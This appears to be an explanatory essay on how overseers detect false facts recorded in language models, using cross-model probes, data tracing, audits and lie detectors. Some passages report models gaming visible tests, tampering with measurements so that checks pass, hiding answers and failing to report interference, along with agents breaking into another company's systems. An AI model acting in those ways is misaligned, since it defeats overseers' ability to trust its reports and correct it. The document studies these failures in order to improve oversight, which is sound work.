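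*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines unexpected behaviour, including mistakes, in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders improved its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone.

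If the second model answers 1913 for the town's bridge, the overseer can first give it only the bridge's name. If it still answers 1913, the date may be correct, but the overseer has no reason to think it came from the first model. If it answers 1913 only when given the first model's activations, and not when given those of a copy that never saw the old newspaper report, the first model has probably kept a trace of the right year alongside the wrong one. Few overseers will have such a copy, because making one requires finding the report in the training text and training the model again without it.

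## Whether a second model can correct the first

A second model's own knowledge may help an overseer learn the fact itself, even though it makes it harder to tell what the first model has recorded. If the first model has the bridge opening in 1931, a model that learned from other text may have 1913, and comparing the two would show that at least one of them is wrong. The comparison is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

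### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two models each record whether bridges opened before 1920. Half of all bridges did, and each model is right 80% of the time. Both models record that a particular bridge opened before 1920. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree in 68% of cases and are right in 0.64/0.68 of those, or about 94%. If they share every error, the second record adds no information, and the overseer's confidence should stay at 80%.

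In between, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A disagreement shows the overseer that one of the models is wrong, but not which one. When the models are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements. If the second is known to be more accurate, the overseer should usually accept its answer, but could then have used the second model alone.

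Agreement on an exact year looks far more convincing. Suppose each model names the right year 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of 99 wrong years at random. Two independent models would hardly ever pick the same wrong year, so when they agreed, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if both learned a wrong year, such as 1931, from the same copied websites, they will agree on that too. The more specific the answer, the more likely it is that two models agree because it is true or because they share a source.

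### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues used a second model to look for self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model gives every time it is sampled. Their *cross-model probe* works as follows:

1. The first model answers a question, and an ordinary probe on its activations gives an error score, s₁.
2. A second model, the *verifier*, reads the question and the first model's answer. It doesn't write anything. A separate probe on its activations gives another error score, s₂.
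3. The final score is (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.
4. The researchers try weights in steps of 0.05 and keep the one that works best on a validation set.

Across four models and two sets of questions, adding the second model's probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would catch about 61% of these errors, up from 48% with the first model's probe alone. When the probes had trained on the other set of questions, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The gain is useful, but self-consistent errors were still harder to detect with both probes than inconsistent errors were with one.

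Tan and colleagues explain the gain by noting that models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the other 90.4%, the larger model may have been right, given a different wrong answer, or given the same wrong answer in only some of its samples. The figure also needs a baseline, because independent models would very rarely repeat each other's exact errors, and 9.6% could be well above that rate.

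The choice of verifier helps to explain where the gain comes from. These are the results for science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

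The small verifiers were no better than the first model but still improved the score, so they must have added something it lacked. The large verifiers helped more, mainly because they were better on their own. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best score came from giving the first model's activations zero weight.

### False agreement

Gorbett and colleagues asked how often two models accept the same falsehood. Using the same 15 models and five datasets as in their test of confident answers, they compared two kinds of *reader*: a model's own yes-or-no answer and a probe on its activations. *False agreement* is the share of false claims that both readers accept. If the readers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

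FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the worse reader makes every error the better one makes. False agreement can therefore differ tenfold between two pairs of readers with the same error rates.

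An overseer who doesn't know which claims are false cannot use this formula. Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for shared errors that can be detected without labels. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A reader that classifies both claims as true must be wrong about one of them, so if two readers both do this, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on false agreement.

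In the paper's example, two readers judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those 10 pairs, both readers also accept the true claim. The floor counts only these six, which gives a lower bound of 6% that can be computed without checking the arithmetic.

The other four errors involve at least one *flip*, in which a reader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both readers flip a pair, each has accepted one claim and rejected its opposite, as it would if it were right, so no analysis of their answers alone can distinguish a shared error from a shared success. For the same reason, if the readers agree on at least one claim in each of the 100 pairs, their answers prove only that the rate of false agreement is between 6% and 100%.

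A distorted record produces flips. A model that has wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1931 will accept "the bridge opened after 1920" and reject "the bridge opened by 1920". A second model that learned from the same websites will do the same, and each model's answers will be consistent. The floor is least informative for the most consistent readers. On a set of yes-no questions about short passages, it certified only 5% of the false agreement between probes of one type, while shared flips accounted for 73%.

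### What probes and different families change

Reading activations reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The researchers made the models' answers accept claims as often as the probes did, because methods that accept more claims will share more errors. Most of the improvement came from the formula's term for independent errors, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The term for correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes made fewer errors, but those errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers. The probes also had the benefit of labelled training examples, which the models' answers lacked.

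Pairing models from different families, by contrast, reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed false agreement, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic-regression probes, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the small advantage disappeared.

If two readers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that its members came from different companies.

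The researchers also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both probes accepted. It worked as well with activations from one model as with activations from both. Ranking the claims by the models' more accurate truth probes worked best, with an AUROC of 0.90. When two probes accept the same false claim, a more accurate probe is more likely to expose the error than a closer comparison of the two.

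### Why the results are compatible

Tan and colleagues found that another model helps, while Gorbett and colleagues found that two models often fail together. Part of the difference is in what they count. Two models that both get a yes-no claim wrong must give the same answer, even if they would have given different wrong dates. Suppose one model wrongly dates the bridge to 1931 and another to 1924. Tan and colleagues would record two different errors. But if the models judged the false claim that the bridge opened after 1920, both would accept it, and Gorbett and colleagues would record a shared error.

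The studies also measure success differently. In the second study, a probe on another model disagreed with only about 40% of the better probe's errors, so the other 60% went unflagged. But with a correlation of around 0.3, a second score can still add information. For example, a verifier that raises a wrong answer's error score from 0.1 to 0.4 improves the ranking that AUROC measures, even though the answer still passes at a threshold of 0.5.

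The studies largely agree that accuracy matters most in a second model. Using a verifier from a different family than the answering model helped a little in Tan and colleagues' test, by about 0.01 in AUROC for models of similar size, but the test covered only one answering model and one set of questions.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some of this excess is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest.

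Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

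Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often just because they are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 74% of the time, κ is (0.74 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.25. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to every option. The researchers compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, so that the result wouldn't just be due to companies training new models on their own older ones. Similarity still rose with accuracy, and harder questions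 explained little of the rise.

Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given the same answer. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

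Two models can share fewer errors even as their errors become more correlated, if the models also become accurate enough. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 8.8% of the time. If the error rates fall to 10% and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong only 5.5% of the time. But the second model then disagrees with 45% of the first model's errors, down from 56%, so it gives the overseer a weaker check on the errors that remain.

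### Adding more models

A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which by a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answers counted as correct were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

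Correlations between pairs of models can also hide questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. Model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, and model B on 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on 2 and 3, at least one model is right on each question. If C is wrong on 1 and 4 instead, all three fail on question 1. In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one error, and every pairwise correlation is zero.

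Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same maths problem. This happened on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The figure is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. If the figure is right, no method of voting or choosing among these models' answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems.

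Even when one model is right, someone still has to identify which one. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 96.7% of the time. Chen tested four systems that used the question to choose which model's answer to accept. The best system closed only 9% of the gap between those two figures, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

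### Models that learned from the same source

Developers often collect training text from the same parts of the web, as *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Shared text is an obvious reason for models to make similar errors, but similar training methods could also contribute. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and proposes both explanations without separating them. The correlation is also hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

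Some models share a base model as well as text. Developers often fine-tune several models from one base, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains how this makes them more likely to be wrong together. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, half of all possible base models would give a wrong answer about the bridge 40% of the time and the other half never would. Each model is then wrong 20% of the time on average, so two built on separate bases are both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Two built on the same base are both wrong 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, because half the time they share a bad base. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot remove a blind spot that comes from the base.

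Models also learn from one another's output. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier correctly identified which of two models had written a response 96.5% of the time. After both models had trained on the same machine-written data, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This experiment concerned style, so it doesn't show that factual errors spread as easily, but a model trained on another's answers is exposed to their mistakes as well as their phrasing.

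A recent hoax shows how several models can repeat an error from the same source. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), researchers in Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated the claims. A patient who consulted all three would have heard the same thing from three companies' products, but would have had no more evidence than the fake papers provided.

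Witnesses who have read the same news report or talked to each other pose the same problem, but each may also have seen the event, and a detective can ask what they saw. A language model's information about the bridge comes only from text, and an overseer can rarely find out which pages the model learned from. Hundreds of independent accounts may exist of a famous bridge, but if only a few pages mention a small one, two models from different companies may well have learned the date from the same page.

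## What an overseer can do when the record is wrong

An overseer can try to keep pages that give a wrong date out of the training text. If those pages get in, someone has to trace the model's answer back to them or check it against evidence from other sources.

Prevention starts with *data provenance*, a record of where each training document came from and what the developer did to it. A developer with good provenance can count a hundred copies of one page as a single source, or drop a website that turns out to be unreliable. Attaching warnings to bad pages probably isn't enough, since labeling documents as false had little effect on the more plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted. Some errors will still get in because nobody can check every page, and the poisoning experiments suggest that even a tiny share of the text can matter.

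### Searching the training text

The simplest way to trace an answer is to look for its words in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose full training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data and keeps the longer and more unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their words match those in the question and answer.

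The data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace can search them quickly because its index lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk and no graphics processors. When a language model graded the results for relevance from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

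*OLMoTrace*'s developers warn that a match doesn't show that the page caused the answer or that the page is correct. Rewording can also hide the source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), *OLMoTrace* performed poorly on longer code snippets because each renamed variable split the matching text into short pieces that appear in many documents.

### Estimating influence

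*Influence functions* aim at causes. They estimate how much training on a document d made an answer q more likely:

influence(d, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(d) is how the loss on the document changes with each weight, and ∇L(q) is the same for the answer. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also made the answer more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some weights than to others. Without that correction, an answer with gradient (2, 1) and a document with gradient (3, 0) give an influence of 2×3 + 1×0 = 6. A document with gradient (−1, 1) gives −1, so training on it made the answer slightly less likely.

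Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a method of this kind, TrackStar, to a model with eight billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. Even the compressed gradients filled 87 terabytes. For 51.5% of the facts tested, the ten passages TrackStar ranked as most influential included one that stated the fact. An ordinary keyword search, BM25, found such a passage for 84.5%. But training the model a little further on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as training it on the keyword search's, so the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the answer.

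For 28.5% of the 1,592 wrong answers traced, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other influential passages shared only a name or a word with the question. When the model said that a work called *Présent* was in English, one influential passage was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" many times. An error like that does not come from a single false page that a developer could remove.

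Another reason errors repeated on many pages are hard to trace is that methods for finding the training documents behind an answer can miss a larger share of them when there are more to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on invented facts, so that only their own documents could have taught it the answers. With one document per fact, TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

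Part of the trouble is that these methods average over a whole document when only a few tokens carry the fact. The usual loss also gives little credit to tokens that the model already predicts well. Yu and colleagues compare it with another loss, the negative log-odds:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Here p is the probability the model gives the token. If p is already 0.99 for "1931" on a page about the bridge, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. So the pages a model learned an error from appear less important as it learns the error better. Switching to the log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

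The strictest test of an influence estimate is to remove the documents and train again. On a separate benchmark, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 46% with both changes and by 30% without them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cautions that other studies have found only a weak correspondence between influence estimates and the effects of changing the data. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *dattri-LLM* (2026), the best estimates had a correlation of 0.845 with the results of retraining, but the test used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and a small set of passages.

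The same software can handle models with 110 billion weights on four high-end graphics processors, at about three times the speed of the fastest alternatives. Its speed test covered 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. OLMo's training text is roughly 18 million times as long, so an overseer would usually need to narrow down the candidate passages with a search that takes little compute before estimating their influence.

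### What outside auditors can see

All of this requires the training data, which most developers keep private. Outside auditors often get much less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

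Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. An auditor who sees only final answers may not even know whether they are genuine. In one of Goyal and colleagues' own experiments, a simulated developer sometimes replaced a small classifier's response to one input with its response to another. A detector that saw only the yes-or-no output did no better than chance at identifying the replacements.

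### Evidence that bypasses the model

The town archive can settle the date of the bridge because its information does not pass through the model, so it is not subject to the limit on what reading the model's internal representations can recover. If the model's record is no better than a coin toss and the archive is right 95% of the time, an overseer who consults the archive will be right 95% of the time. This assumes that the archive's evidence has a separate origin from the model's record.

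Checking becomes harder when the model can affect the instruments, as in the story of the diamond and the doctored camera. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the story into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called a vault, which is then changed by lines of code labelled "protector" and "robber". Three checks test for a diamond's shine, its hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber code removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass because a rock of equal hardness remains and altered functions fake the other two results.

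The researchers trained a model to predict the checks, then tried to determine from its activations whether the diamond was really there. They had correct labels only for simple programs that could not contain tampering. For one method, they used complicated programs where the checks disagreed, because an attempt to fake three measurements will sometimes fake only two. They trained a probe to distinguish these programs from the simple ones, then used it on programs where every check passed. They tested the method on this dataset and three others, which included stories about AI systems deceiving auditors. It beat simple alternatives on all but one dataset, but on most it fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers.

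Later work has not closed that gap. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tried flagging any example whose internal readings were far from those on easy, trusted questions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many versions of this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) and found none that worked across all their models and tasks.

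None of these methods helps if the trick also makes the model's internal record wrong. A second camera that the model has no information about could still show the empty pedestal, because a plan designed to fake the first camera's image would not be designed to fake the second's.

Software developers already use a similar check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests and held back others that combined the same features in realistic ways. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a hidden test does not prove that an agent was gaming the visible ones, since an honest attempt can also contain a bug. An overseer who only wants to know whether the program works does not need to settle the motive, because the failed test reveals a fault in either case.

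However, a hidden sensor loses its value with use. If developers keep adjusting a model until the second camera's footage looks fine, they may select a model that makes both cameras show a false picture. Sensors also break, and some facts, such as what a demolished bridge looked like in 1913, may no longer be measurable.

### Eyewitness safeguards for models

Most of the rules that protect witnesses from contamination have some counterpart in an audit, although researchers have tried only some of them.

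| Safeguard for witnesses | Counterpart for models | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interview before any lineup | Question and read the model before further training | Tried in experiments that compare a model before and after fine-tuning |
| Film the procedure | Keep earlier versions of the model and complete transcripts | Earlier versions used in research; keeping them for outside auditors is a proposal |
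| Use an officer who does not know the suspect | Ask neutral questions, and use a judge that has not seen the answer | Tried |
| Include fillers | Add decoys whose answers the auditor knows | Tried for concealed knowledge and for cheating; a proposal for disputed facts |
| Record confidence immediately | Record the model's answers before anyone pressures it | Tried |
| Do not repeat the lineup | Use a fresh conversation each time, and keep a final test hidden | Tried |

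Several of these featured in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest to build lie detectors for models with 27 billion to 120 billion weights. The organisers first established what each model believed by asking it repeatedly without any pressure to lie. They then labelled a later answer as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the contest, used a small language model as a judge. The judge answered each question before seeing the suspect model's reply, so the reply could not influence its own answer. It later chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, in case it favoured whichever came first. The organisers were wise to keep the final test data secret throughout, because teams could submit a new detector every half hour, and EleutherAI found that detectors with almost identical public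 scores could behave very differently on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

But a judge that relies on its own knowledge is checking facts, so it would flag a model that sincerely reports 1931 just as it would flag a liar, as EleutherAI partly acknowledges. An overseer worried about distorted records might welcome this, provided the judge has the right date.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants decoys by hiding solutions and test files where a coding agent should not look. An agent that opens one has certainly broken the rules, but agents may also cheat in ways the decoys don't catch, so the measured rate of cheating is only a lower bound. Planting false facts in a model to test a detection method would have the same limitation. If auditors implant 20 errors and the method detects 15, they have learned only that it catches about three quarters of errors like the ones they implanted.

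Asking a model whether something has interfered with it seems to be a poor safeguard. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the output of 19 models while they were writing. The text after the change was less predictable to all of them, which suggests that they detected the change, but almost none reported tampering. When a model did mention the oddity, it attributed it to something innocent, such as a typing error. Witnesses who deny that an officer's comment influenced them are no more reliable.

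### Where the comparison fails

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so an auditor, unlike a detective, can start a new one and ask again with no trace of the first attempt. The rule against retesting therefore applies to developers who use test results to revise a model, and much less to an auditor who only asks questions. But even a thousand new conversations don't provide independent evidence, because every copy of the model carries the same record.

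The training files may also still contain the text that the model read. A developer can then look up the page, delete it and retrain the model, whereas nobody can replay a robbery to see what the witness saw.

In other respects the auditor is worse off. The model never saw the bridge itself, and an open question about its date doesn't include fillers, which are answers known to be wrong that would expose a mistake if the model chose one.

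### A wrong dose, from the first question to the report

Suppose a hospital auditor is testing a medical model. The correct dose of an invented drug for children is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the model answers 25. The auditor does not know the correct dose, and a truth probe rates 25 as true.

1. **Repeat the question.** The auditor saves a copy of the model and asks for the dose in 50 fresh conversations, varying the wording and never suggesting a figure. The answer is 25 every time. A range of answers would have pointed to a missing record.
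2. **Remove any pressure.** The auditor deletes the hospital's instructions and asks again in the form of an exam question. If the model had now answered 15, it would probably have been withholding the truth, and the next step would have been to find out what had suppressed it. The answer is still 25.
3. **Test the probe on known doses.** Among 10, 15, 25 and 40, the probe rates only 25 as true. The auditor then tries it on other drugs whose doses are known, including some that the model gets wrong. Say that the model is right about 950 of 1,000 doses that it states consistently, and that the probe rates 90% of the right doses and 80% of the wrong ones as true. That makes 855 right doses and 40 wrong ones. Before using the probe, the auditor could be 95% confident in such a dose, and the probe's approval raises this only to about 95.5%.
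4. **Ask a second model.** It answers 15, so at least one of the models is wrong. Had it answered 25, both might have learned the same mistake.
5. **Go back to an earlier version.** Before its medical training, the model answered 15. The later training evidently changed the answer. If the earlier version had also answered 25, the auditor would have had to search the much larger original training text.
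6. **Trace the source.** A keyword search of the medical training text finds nine documents that give 25, all copied from one table, and one that gives 15. The developer removes the nine, repeats the medical training, and the answer returns to 15.
7. **Check outside the model.** The auditor consults the drug's current official label, which gives 15, and a pharmacist confirms it.

The sixth check establishes only why the model answered 25, not whether 25 is correct. If a regulator had recently raised the dose from 15 to 25, the nine documents would have been up to date, and removing them would have replaced a correct answer with an old one. An overseer can rule this out only by checking the label.

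An outside auditor might have neither the earlier version nor the training text, and would have to stop after the fourth check. The auditor should then report that the model consistently gives 25, that its internal states are consistent with that answer, and that the auditor cannot tell from the model whether the dose is correct. The hospital can then block the answer until a pharmacist has looked up the dose. If the auditor instead reported that the answer had passed a truth probe, the hospital might well give the answer to a nurse.

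### The case for reading the model anyway

This example understates how useful internal reading is, because the model's answer matched what it had recorded. If it had recorded 15 but answered 25, a reading might have quickly exposed the difference, while a search of the training text would have shown only that the text contained the right dose. Dingeto's recognition test identified most of the answers that models were hiding because they had been instructed to.

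Access to activations can also greatly reduce the number of transcripts an overseer needs. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on lie detection, a probe given one hidden layer and trained on 100 transcripts had an AUROC of 0.92. Training on 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers gave 0.90. Using the layer with all 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC to 0.98, and deeper layers added little.

An overseer cannot check some answers against outside records. Whether a model suspects a test or is pursuing a hidden goal is a fact about its internal state, so outside evidence can bear on it only indirectly, through what the model does. Even for ordinary facts, nobody can look up millions of answers, and a reading of the model's internal representations that takes little compute could help an overseer decide which ones to check first.

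The results so far are mixed. Goyal and colleagues' probes averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, and all five linear probes that EleutherAI tested ranked lies the wrong way round on at least one new dataset. In the contest, adding internal information raised EleutherAI's score modestly, from 0.926 to 0.945. But its researchers expect judges that check facts to become less effective as the models they examine become more capable. Once a model has much more information than its judge, contradictions between its answers and its own record may be among the few remaining signs of deception.

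If a reading contradicts the model's answer, the overseer should investigate straight away. If it agrees, as it did for the dose of 25, the model is less likely to be concealing something, but the overseer still needs to check the dose.
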